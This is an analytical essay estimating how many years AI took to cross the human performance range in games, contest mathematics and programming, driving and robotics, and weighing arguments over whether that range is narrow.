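Two months later, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the world championship for university teams. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven (Mail.ru, *Cтуденты СПбГУ победили на чемпионате мира по спортивному программированию*). OpenAI said that its system worked under the students' five-hour limit and that an official judge marked its submissions (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that the models could run their code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind's entry, which competed under the organisers'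 guidance, solved ten problems (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A one-problem lead over a student team in one contest is weak evidence that AI had passed the best programmers. The AtCoder finals of July 2026 are much stronger evidence. OpenAI's system won both divisions against twelve of the best competitors in the world, even though the organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people. In the algorithm division it solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve could solve, though one of the five took it about three hours. OpenAI sponsored the event and hasn't said how much computation its system used.

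A second developer produced a similar result the next month. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialised version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 at the IOI, under the contestants' limits on time, internet use and submissions. The human winner scored 498.27. The developers ran this test themselves, but during the contest rather than afterwards. The next ICPC finals are due in Dubai in November 2026, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*.

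July 2026 is therefore a reasonable end date for programming contests, and the crossing took about five years. A narrow human range doesn't explain the speed. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, and the best people have reached about 4,000, which is about 2,750 points above AlphaCode. In chess, the gap between a beginner and the best human is about 2,080 points. Nobody has published a Codeforces rating for the 2026 system, but if it performs as well as the best humans, AI has gained over 600 points a year since AlphaCode, compared with 43 a year in chess.

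### Whether the crossings were really ten times faster

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student's MATH score, 2022 | Gold medallist's MATH score, 2024 | 2¼ |
| Beginner at contest mathematics, 2021–2022 | Perfect IMO score, 2026 | 4–5 |
| AlphaCode, early 2022 | ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 3½ |
| Beginner at contest programming, about 2021 | AtCoder finals, 2026 | about 5 |

The forecast based on the three board games gave only about a 1% chance of a crossing that took five years or less. Either language models broke the pattern or the two kinds of crossing aren't comparable, and the second explanation has some merit.

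In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. This probably shouldn't count as beginner level, because STUDENT, unlike a human beginner, couldn't read problems that were worded freely. If it did count, AI would have taken 62 years to cross the human range in mathematics, longer than in chess. Researchers had also been trying to get computers to write programs since the 1960s, but Li and colleagues describe most work before language models as limited to special-purpose languages or short snippets of code.

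The recent start dates for mathematics and programming are sound, but they leave out decades of failed attempts. Nearly all the work on chess took place after machines had entered the human range, while most of the history of AI in mathematics and programming came before that point. All three fields took around 50 to 60 years to get from the first serious attempts to the top human level.

Computing power also grew much faster for language models than for chess programs, where it rose by 38% a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that multiplies it by roughly 1,000 to 3,000, an increase that would have taken 22 to 25 years at the chess rate. Measured by growth in computing power, the programming crossing was about half as long as the one in chess, instead of a tenth, so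 most of the difference disappears. The comparison is rough, since chess programs used their computing power during games and language models use much of theirs in training.

Contest problems also suit the way developers train and run these systems. They are short, and a computer can check an answer immediately, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the successful ones. Checking also helps during the contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system for the 2024 IOI scored 213 points with the normal 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, just enough for gold. A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems within the normal limit, though OpenAI tested it after the event, with more recent training data.

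Ginsburg gives a similar example for a much smaller Nemotron model. It scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before special training and 291 afterwards. With a procedure that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised its solutions, it scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438. Tasks without a quick way to check answers would not allow this, so AI could take much longer to cross the human range on them. Even in programming, the check has to be reliable. Li and colleagues found that in older datasets, 30–60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

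Memorised answers explain less of the models' success, because AlphaCode's training data all predated its test problems and the contests of 2025 and 2026 used new ones. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* overstates the case when it argues that, because the IMO screens for novelty, solving its problems requires original insight and not retrieval from training data. The screening removes problems that closely resemble known ones, but familiar techniques can still solve a new problem, and a model has seen far more worked solutions than any teenager. Human contestants also prepare from past problems, so this is an advantage in the amount of practice, not cheating, much like AlphaGo Zero's millions of games.

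### Research mathematics and software work

*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark that mathematicians wrote to test research-level mathematics, compares models with five teams of five people on 79 of its problems. Some teams were made up of students with olympiad medals, and one of researchers with doctorates. Together the teams solved at most about half of the problems, counting any problem that at least one team solved. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to beat that combined total.

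This suggests the skill extends beyond school contests. But the strongest single team was made up of mathematics students with olympiad experience, not the researchers, so these problems may require the same speed and breadth as contests. Research also involves choosing a question and working on it for months without knowing whether it has an answer. Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, before any model had a perfect IMO score, and newer models may do considerably better.

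The evidence for software is more indirect. AtCoder's heuristic division is the contest closest to professional work, because nobody knows the best possible solution and contestants keep improving theirs for hours. OpenAI's system won it easily in 2026, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. But the contest supplied a precise description of the task and a program that scored every attempt. Professional programmers often have to find out what a customer wants, change a large program that other people wrote, and avoid breaking parts that no test covers. Contest rankings don't measure these skills, so the length of the real software tasks that models can complete is a more useful guide.

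## Is there a common pattern, and can it forecast the next task

Machines took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and about five years in contest programming. The table lists these and every other case with usable dates. The estimates for the first six tasks are those AI Impacts published. The estimates for the next seven are geometric means of the shortest and longest plausible crossing times. The shortest time runs from the latest plausible start to the earliest plausible end, and the longest runs from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end.

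| Task | Start | End | Estimate (years) | Shortest–longest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 30–56 | unsourced start, good end |
| Checkers | 1956 | 1994 | 38 | 33–45 | good, but the best human withdrew ill |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | 29–49 | guessed start, good end |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 21 | 8 to over 28 | best human not yet matched |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 1–10 | seven people define the range |
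| Jeopardy | about 2007 | 2011 | at least 10 | 2–19 | top measured, rest guessed |
| Othello | about 1977 | 1981–1997 | 9 | 4–20 | early end is one expert's opinion |
| Backgammon | 1970s | 1993–1995 | 19 | 14–25 | vague start, fair end |
| Shogi | 1975–1985 | 2013–2017 | 34 | 28–42 | vague start, fair end |
| No-limit poker, two players | 1983–2007 | 2017 | 18 | 10–34 | disputed start, very good end |
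| Dota 2, restricted | 2013–2018 | 2019 | 2.4 | 1–6 | vague start, two wins at the end |
| Contest mathematics | 2021–2022 | 2026 | 4.5 | 4–5 | fair, but contestants are under 20 |
| Contest programming | about 2021 | 2025–2026 | 4.5 | 4–5 | fair start, good end |
| Diabetic retinopathy | no record | 2016 | – | – | top of the range only |

Most disputes about dates are small compared with the differences between tasks. AI Impacts made two sets of estimates for the board games, and the other set was roughly 40 years for chess, 25 for Go and 40 for checkers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the date when the program Shredder 9 passed human level at 2005, a year before Rybka.

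### Pooling the estimates

If the next task is a random draw from the same pool as AI Impacts' six tasks, we can reuse the method from the board-game forecast, with more cases and a much wider spread.

The natural logarithms of 49, 38, 30, 21, 10 and 3 are 3.89, 3.64, 3.40, 3.04, 2.30 and 1.10. Their mean is 2.90, and exp(2.90) is about 18 years, the geometric mean of the six estimates. Their standard deviation is 1.04. With six cases the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.015, so the 90% interval for a new task is

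exp(2.90 ± 2.015 × 1.04 × √(1 + 1/6)) = exp(2.90 ± 2.26)

or about 2 to 170 years. Even the average is uncertain, since six cases as scattered as these are compatible with a typical crossing of anywhere from 8 to 43 years.

The calculation also treats three doubtful numbers as exact. The figures for Go and Jeopardy are lower bounds, and the StarCraft figure stops short of the best human. Jeopardy's ten years also came from a guess based on other games, so it shouldn't count as a separate observation. Here is the same calculation with different cases:

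| Cases pooled | Number | Geometric mean (years) | Standard deviation of logarithms | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six estimates | 6 | 18 | 1.04 | 1.9–174 |
| Without Jeopardy | 5 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.5–276 |
| Without Jeopardy or image classification | 4 | 33 | 0.36 | 13–85 |
| All thirteen in the table above | 13 | 12 | 1.02 | 1.9–82 |

Removing the guess widens the interval, because the guess was fairly close to the middle and five cases give a less precise estimate than six. Using roughly three years for Jeopardy, as the record of Watson's software suggests, would widen it further, to between about 1 year and about 230 years.

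Image classification matters far more. Without it, the lower end of the interval rises from 1.5 years to 13. So the main reason to expect that a crossing might take only two years is one task on which seven people define the human range. The two contests and Dota 2, included in the last row, now provide better evidence of short crossings. But the standard deviation barely changes when the number of cases grows from six to thirteen, which suggests that the interval is wide partly because the tasks differ, not just because there are few cases.

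A forecast of 2 to 170 years is so wide that hardly any result could contradict it. Of the seven tasks that AI Impacts didn't estimate, only Dota 2 could fall outside that range, and only if its crossing took one year, the shortest estimate. Someone who applied the forecast to contest programming in 2021 would have expected the crossing to end around 2039, with a 90% interval of 2023 to 2195. It ended in 2025 or 2026, well inside the interval, but the interval was too wide to help anyone plan.

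Taken at face value, the forecast gives a new task about a 15% chance of a crossing in under five years, 65% for five to fifty years and 20% for longer. It gives only a 2 or 3% chance of a crossing in less than a year, which counts against the idea that machines usually go from beginner to champion almost at once. It puts the chance of a crossing in less than a month at about 1 in 400. That figure deserves little trust, because it assumes that the logarithms of crossing times follow a normal distribution even at the extremes, and six or even thirteen cases are too few to check that.

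### Why the times differ so much

Part of the spread in crossing times comes from where researchers put the two ends of the human range. For image classification, this choice changes the estimate from one year to ten. But it can't explain the whole spread, because chess, checkers, Go and shogi took at least 28 years on any plausible dates, while Dota 2, contest mathematics and contest programming took at most six.

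A related explanation is that people practise some tasks much harder than others. This explains quite well why machines took three years to cross the human range in image classification, and it helps explain Othello, which people had studied for only a few years when programs caught up. It fits programming contests less well, because their human range in rating points seems at least as wide as that of chess, yet machines crossed it about ten times as fast.

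Research effort also affects how long a task takes, but differences in effort don't explain which tasks were quicker. Checkers took 38 calendar years with perhaps 18 years of active work, so neglect can clearly add time. But Othello was one of the quicker board games even though the program Iago took one person about five months, and chess was the slowest despite steady attention throughout.

Growth in computation is a better explanation, because accounting for it shrinks the tenfold difference between chess and contest programming to about twofold. Othello doesn't fit this explanation either, because programs crossed the human range there on the same slowly improving computers as in chess.

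The remaining possible explanation is a change of method. In image classification, Dota 2 and the two contests, the method that finally matched the best humans was in use at or soon after the start of the crossing, and the crossing was short. In Go, backgammon and poker, that method arrived late, so the total includes years or decades of work with weaker methods. This explanation fits most of the cases, even Othello, where programmers could use alpha-beta search from the start. Chess is an exception, because its crossing was long even though programs searched in much the same way from the 1960s until they passed the best human.

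Shogi programmers could use the same method, yet shogi took 28 to 42 years. A more serious problem is that nobody can tell in advance which method will be good enough to reach the top. Go programs using tree search gained about a rank a year from 2006 to 2015, which left them about three ranks below the best professionals on the rank scale. At that pace they would have caught up in about 2018, a year or two later than they did with neural networks. Experts in 2015 expected it to take at least ten years. They may have been right that tree search alone would stall, but no one can know how much time neural networks saved.

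### Old board games and newer tasks

These explanations are hard to test against each other because they mostly divide the tasks the same way. The table groups the thirteen cases by start date and type of task. Poker appears twice because its start date is so uncertain.

| | Board games | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start before 1990 | chess 49, checkers 38, shogi 34, Go over 30, backgammon 19, Othello 9 | poker 34, if counted from 1983 |
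| Start after 1990 | none | StarCraft 21, Jeopardy at least 10, image classification 3, Dota 2 2.4, mathematics 4.5, programming 4.5; poker 10, if counted from 2007 |

The six board games have a geometric mean crossing time of 26 years, while the six other tasks, excluding poker, have one of about 6 years. Crossings may have become about four times faster, or board games may be slow. Every board game in the table started early and nearly everything else started late, so task type is confounded with start date and the numbers fit both explanations equally well.

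Poker could be the most informative case for testing whether an early start explains a slow crossing, because it is the only task outside board games that may have started early. However, its start date is one of the least certain. If ORAC was at beginner level in 1983, poker took as long as the slower board games, and its early start looks like the reason. If the count starts with Polaris in 2007, poker belongs with the newer tasks and doesn't help answer the question.

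AlphaZero, which learned three board games within hours, comes closest to filling the empty cell. It suggests that crossing time depends on the date rather than the type of task. But Othello and shogi started at about the same time, and shogi took at least eight years longer, even using the dates that make the difference smallest.

Start date also reflects differences in resources and methods. A task with a 2021 start date had faster growth in computation, better methods and bigger budgets than one with a 1957 start date. Thirteen cases, many with shared methods and some with shared researchers, are not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

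### Crossings that haven't finished

The table would show some speed-up even if crossings weren't getting faster, because it includes a task only once machines have roughly matched the best human. If machines entered the human range on a task in 2012, that task can be in the table only if the crossing took 14 years or less.

To see how large this effect is, suppose crossing times have always had a median of 18 years, with the same spread as AI Impacts' six estimates. A researcher who looked in 2026 would find this:

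| Machines reached beginner level in | Share of crossings finished by 2026 | Median crossing among the finished ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 90% | 16 years |
| 2012 | 40% | 8 years |
| 2021 | 11% | 3 years |

The recent crossings look about five times faster than the old ones, even though every task is assumed to have the same chance of being slow, because the slow recent ones haven't finished. On these numbers, contest mathematics and contest programming would be two quick cases out of perhaps eighteen tasks where machines entered the human range at about the same time. Testing whether crossings have really become faster would require listing all of those tasks, including the dull and disappointing ones, and checking how many are finished, which nobody seems to have done.

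The forecast interval extends to 170 years, but the part above about 75 years is extrapolation. Strachey's checkers program first ran in 1951, so no crossing in these records could have lasted longer than that.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index last changed in 2022, lists five tasks: chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy. Machines had already reached expert level or better at all five, so the index leaves out unfinished crossings. A list of dated crossings can also leave out very fast ones. AI Impacts noted, for example, that it hadn't looked into arithmetic closely enough to include it. A calculator that can add at all adds faster and more reliably than a person, so it never spends years as a beginner. The unfinished crossings probably matter more for a forecast, because people want forecasts for tasks that machines can't yet do well.

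Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep these patients in the data and record that each survived at least as long as the study followed them. The same method could work for tasks where AI is still crossing the human range, but each task would need a start date and a definition of the finish. These can be hard to establish, as they are for driving and robotic manipulation (the handling of physical objects).

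### Driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The best independent comparison with people is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

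The result depends partly on judgement, because companies have to report scrapes that a private driver would ignore. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and kept only the 22% that they thought a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have had, over a larger total of 271 million miles to the end of June 2026.

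Both comparisons use average drivers, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. AI finishes crossing the human range only when it reaches the level of the best human, and we can't identify the best driver from crash counts. The IIHS figures imply about one reportable crash per 250,000 miles of human driving, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average about two in forty years. But even if all drivers were equally good, about one in seven would have none in that time by luck.

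Robotaxis also make mistakes that a nervous learner driver would probably avoid. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars in May 2026 after an empty one drove into standing water in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. The software slowed the cars for flooded roads but didn't always stop them. During power cuts in San Francisco the previous December, cars stalled in traffic while they waited for overloaded staff to confirm how to cross intersections where the signals were out.

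The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes later problems. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways because cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States. Federal regulators were also asking why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it.

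How far AI has progressed through the human range in driving depends on the rules of the comparison, much as it does in StarCraft. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars have passed the average driver. If the 2020 service was already as good as a new driver, that crossing has lasted at least six years. But the crossing may not have started if a car has to cope wherever a person can. IIHS notes that cars able to drive themselves under all conditions don't exist yet. A newly licensed teenager can at least attempt to drive on a flooded street, on a freeway or past a policeman directing traffic.

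### Robotic manipulation

Robots that handle objects are further behind. AI Impacts placed them in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range on some tasks, and cited an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. At a constant pace, the rest would take about 2,000 years. That is a poor forecast, since progress has been much quicker lately, but an average of finished crossings leaves out slow, unfinished cases like this one.

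A machine built for one job can now come fairly close to human performance. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company claims that 99.5% of its folds succeeded and that it worked at 68% of a human worker's pace. At that pace, the robot would fold as much in 18 hours as a person does in about 12, which is more than one ordinary shift. This puts it well inside the human range on this task.

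Robots do much worse when their surroundings vary. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* reports, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that robots safely complete about 12% of household tasks in real homes. Their success rate in software simulations is 89.4%, up from 48% in 2022. A forecast based on the simulations alone would suggest that robots have nearly finished crossing the human range.

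The robot maker Figure reported better results in September 2026. Its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not trained in, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job. Figure ran the test itself, on tasks the robots had trained for elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that robots improved from 12% to 56% within the year. Epoch AI warns that developers rarely demonstrate this kind of transfer to new places and objects, and finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

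The language models that won programming contests don't solve the problem either. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. None got any laundry into the washing machine, which Laurente-Ticong considers the most telling result. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, still scored 71 out of 100, because it did well at tasks such as walking through a warehouse and playing a toy piano, and because unfinished tasks earned partial credit.

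Better control software may close some of the gap, even without better models. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, engineers rewrote the control software around an earlier Astra model, or possibly the same one. This cut the median time to stand three bottles upright, which takes a person a few seconds, from 16.6 minutes to 4.

As in image classification, human beginners are already skilled, because any adult has been picking up plates for decades. General-purpose robots are still below the beginner's level, so we can't yet time their crossing of the human range. Towel-folding robots are within that range, but only on one narrow task.

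### Effective compute instead of years

Effective compute might be a better unit than calendar years, which don't account for effort. It is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation counts as a doubling. We could then count the doublings between a beginner-level program and one that matches the best human.

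This would deal with some of the problems above. The twenty years when checkers research was idle would matter only because of the computers and methods that other fields produced in that time.

Chess has the best data, but the answer is still very uncertain. If computing power grew by 38% a year from 1957 to 2006, it rose about 7 million-fold, or 23 doublings. Software also improved. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the improvement in Stockfish between 2013 and 2021 was worth about five doublings of speed, while processors doubled in speed three times. If software had contributed in that proportion since 1957, the crossing would have taken about 61 doublings of hardware and software combined, a factor of around 2 × 10¹⁸. The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 300 billion. Chess programs of that period also used their computation during games, not in training,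 so even these figures fit the definition only loosely.

Go allows a comparison with the training method held fixed. AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner after 3 hours of training and was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36, so surpassing AlphaGo Lee took 12 times as much computation as reaching beginner level, or fewer than four doublings. This figure is probably too low, because the network was large enough for champion-level play from the start of training, and a much smaller one could have reached beginner level with far less computation.

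A proper estimate for any task requires knowing the least computation a program needs to reach each end of the human range. Researchers would also have to test old and new methods at several levels of computation, to measure how much less the newer ones need for the same performance. And they would have to work out how much training computation extra thinking time during a game or exam can replace. Image classification would be a good place to start because researchers can retrain the old networks on the same photographs, though they would need to test more people than the five friends and two annotators already tested.

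Robotics may need yet another unit. When Figure trained its model without its dataset of human behaviour, but with the same task-specific data and other training conditions, the model completed 9% of the household trials instead of 56%. Market Business News attributes the difference to the dataset. It is unclear how many doublings of computation a dataset of recorded human movements should count as, or whether any amount of computation could replace it.

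## The argument that the human range is narrow

According to an older argument, AI will pass through the human range almost at once, although most of the known crossings took years or decades. The reasoning is that human brains are very alike, so a machine that matches the least capable person should need only small changes to match the most capable. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008).

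Yudkowsky contrasted two diagrams. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how people rank each other in daily life. The second shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He measured distance "in the space of brain designs". Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, and he thought both were much further from a chimpanzee than from each other.

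At a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far to the right on the diagram. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for minds from science fiction, such as a computer the size of a planet. He admitted that fiction isn't evidence, but he had another reason to think minds could be smarter than Einstein's. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over food, not for physics, and people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

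The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a sentence quoted on the website organism.earth, he wrote that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when viewed less parochially. According to Miles Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom also thought the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything.

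### Three claims in one diagram

People have used the diagram to support three different claims:

- There is a vast amount of room above the best humans.
- Humans differ very little in brain design compared with the differences between species.
- AI will cross the human range quickly.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that human brains are similar and that intelligence can go above the human level, but it doesn't forecast how fast AI will improve. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. His *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a gradual alternative, in which computers gain two IQ points a year, matching the village idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2120. The dates are invented for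 illustration, but they show why the speed matters, since people would have seventy years to prepare in the gradual case and only a day in the other.

AI can take a long time to cross the human range even when it can go far beyond the best human. In chess, machines took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion, though engines since 2006 have played far better than any person. Some researchers also doubt that AI can go so far beyond human intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted by Brundage, suggested that growing complexity could stop both human and artificial intelligence from going much further, which might explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains.

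The similarity of human brains seems more relevant to speed, but the argument from anatomy would also apply to mice. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out in a comment on the essay that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If shared parts meant that little work remained, an AI as clever as a mouse would be nearly as clever as Einstein. The forecast follows only if differences in brain design match differences in how hard it is to build a machine with the same ability.

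### Grace's reply

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) rejected this link between brain design and difficulty. AI Impacts gives a longer version of her reply, which begins by pointing out that people range from complete inability to mastery on most tasks. Someone in a coma can't recognise a cat, and some people are only slightly better at it.

People with some skill also differ widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100.

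These figures don't measure the width of the human range very well. A zero on the Putnam partly reflects how hard the questions are, and an easier exam would spread out the bottom third and bring the top scorers closer together. AI Impacts also acknowledges that some of the differences may come from learning or from skills that have little to do with general intelligence.

The history of AI is better evidence. Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess, checkers and Go, so crossings are not always quick. AI as a whole could still cross the range quickly, and AI Impacts warned that general intelligence might behave differently from board games, partly because training may affect it less.

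Grace then used an analogy to explain how nearly identical brains could differ so much in performance. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some can barely move. These slow cars may be fast cars with broken fuel tanks, which take only an afternoon to repair because nearly all the design work is already done. A person building a car from scratch could match the slowest of them and still be far from matching the fastest, since getting from the first working car to a rocket car took about two centuries.

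Harmful mutations could play the part of the broken fuel tanks. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, a mutation that arises at rate u per generation and costs its carriers a fraction s of their offspring settles at a frequency of about

u/s

Suppose a harmful mutation in a given gene arises once in 100,000 copies and reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%. About one copy of that gene in 1,000 will then be faulty. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way, the average person, with two copies of each, carries about ten faulty ones, and some people carry many more than others. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so people would differ in ability whether improving the design was easy or almost impossible.

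Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead humans long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living ones. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said this supported her point, because two brains can look alike and still differ in the ways that matter.

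The same reader asked whether computers could quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace replied that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has built, so it would be strange for a good design to exist only in broken copies that were easy to fix. AlphaGo Zero comes close to being such a case, because its design was good enough from the start to surpass a champion, and 36 hours of training took it from random play to being stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. But researchers took decades to arrive at that design, and Grace's argument is about how hard it is to design AI.

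Her argument has an important limit, which AI Impacts notes at the top of its page. If people would differ in ability no matter how hard AI is to improve, we can learn almost nothing about the pace of AI progress from those differences. The mutation argument therefore removes one reason to expect a quick crossing but doesn't give a reason to expect a slow one.

AI Impacts suggests that research on the causes of human differences could reveal more. For instance, if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that giving an AI more computation has large effects. Grace also allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly more intelligent human.

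### Alexander's four explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and then found Grace's data convincing too. In 2017 he considered four ways to reconcile them.

He began with Grace's argument about mutations, which he thought left too much unexplained. Mutations can account for differences between people, but a mouse still seems immeasurably further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein. If so, AI should still spend far longer below the human range than inside it. This is a fair objection to mutations as a full explanation of slow crossings, though Grace had offered them only to show that similar brains don't imply a quick crossing.

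He next suggested that brains may not be built for tasks like chess. He compared the brain to an expensive gaming computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. To do her homework, the child builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it manages only a few operations a second, however powerful the computer is. In the same way, a brain that can work out the path of a ball in an instant may struggle to multiply two-digit numbers. A bad chess player would then be using a tiny part of the brain's power and a grandmaster much more, so the human range in chess would be very wide.

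Alexander's own counterexample was driving, which relies on the recognition and coordination that brains evolved for. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, so machines could also spend years inside the human range on a task that suits the brain. That still seems right, because although Waymo's cars have since passed the average driver on the city streets where they operate, by 2026 Waymo had run a driverless service open to the public for six years without showing that its cars matched the best drivers.

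His third explanation was that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes badly with ice or animals on the road. Its overall performance may fall within the human range even though it drives nothing like a human. Alexander thought it would be a strange coincidence for such mixed abilities to put machines in the human range so often.

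A good answer from one of his readers is that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Nobody tests whether a person can compile a spreadsheet as fast as a computer, or whether a computer can charm voters at a political event. If researchers mostly measure crossing times for tasks on which machines and people are evenly matched for a while, long crossings will seem more common than they are. AlphaStar fits this explanation well, since it controlled its units very precisely but made mistakes such as trapping itself in its own base.

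Finally, Alexander asked whether the human range might be enormous. He invented a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI needs five years to reach 20 and then gains four points a year, it reaches the village idiot after 12½ years and Einstein after 50. It spends 37½ of those 50 years, or three-quarters, inside the human range.

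To see whether such a scale is plausible, he looked at the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but the gap between chimpanzee and human is larger as a difference (5 versus 2), so the figures can support either diagram.

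Brain volumes weakly support Alexander's idea. In a sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. The smallest of these brains was at least 550 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's, so the gap between chimpanzees and these men is similar in size to the spread among the men. But volume is a poor measure of intelligence, and this comparison is not evidence about Einstein in particular.

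A truly wide human range would partly reassure people who worry about a sudden takeoff, because AI would take a long time to cross it in areas such as scientific planning, as it did in chess. But it would also give them a reason to worry. Evolution produced humans from apes quickly, so if the distance it covered was that large, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He noted that AI progress up to 2017 hadn't followed this pattern, since improving chess engines and self-driving cars took a lot of work.

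### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the previous few years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the gap was "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey", and that AI had arguably reached village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

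Some readers were puzzled because they took the original diagram to be about the range of possible minds, not dates. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently village-idiot to apparently Einstein level, but he had not withdrawn his claim that there is vast room above human intelligence.

Seven percent of 75 years is 5¼ years. That is close to the five years AI took to cross the human range in contest programming, and about a tenth of the time it took in chess. It is also about sixty times as long as the month Alexander once imagined a "hard takeoff" taking. In an earlier debate, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point improve enormously within weeks or hours. But he was describing AI far more capable than the models of 2025, so their progress isn't evidence for or against that prediction.

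The figure of 5¼ years is hard to interpret because the crossing hadn't finished. Counting back from 2025 puts its start in 2020, the year of GPT-3. If AI reached village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, the crossing had been under way for about a year when Yudkowsky wrote, and for a little over two years by late 2026. With either start date, the full crossing will take longer than the time elapsed so far, unless AI had already reached Einstein's level.

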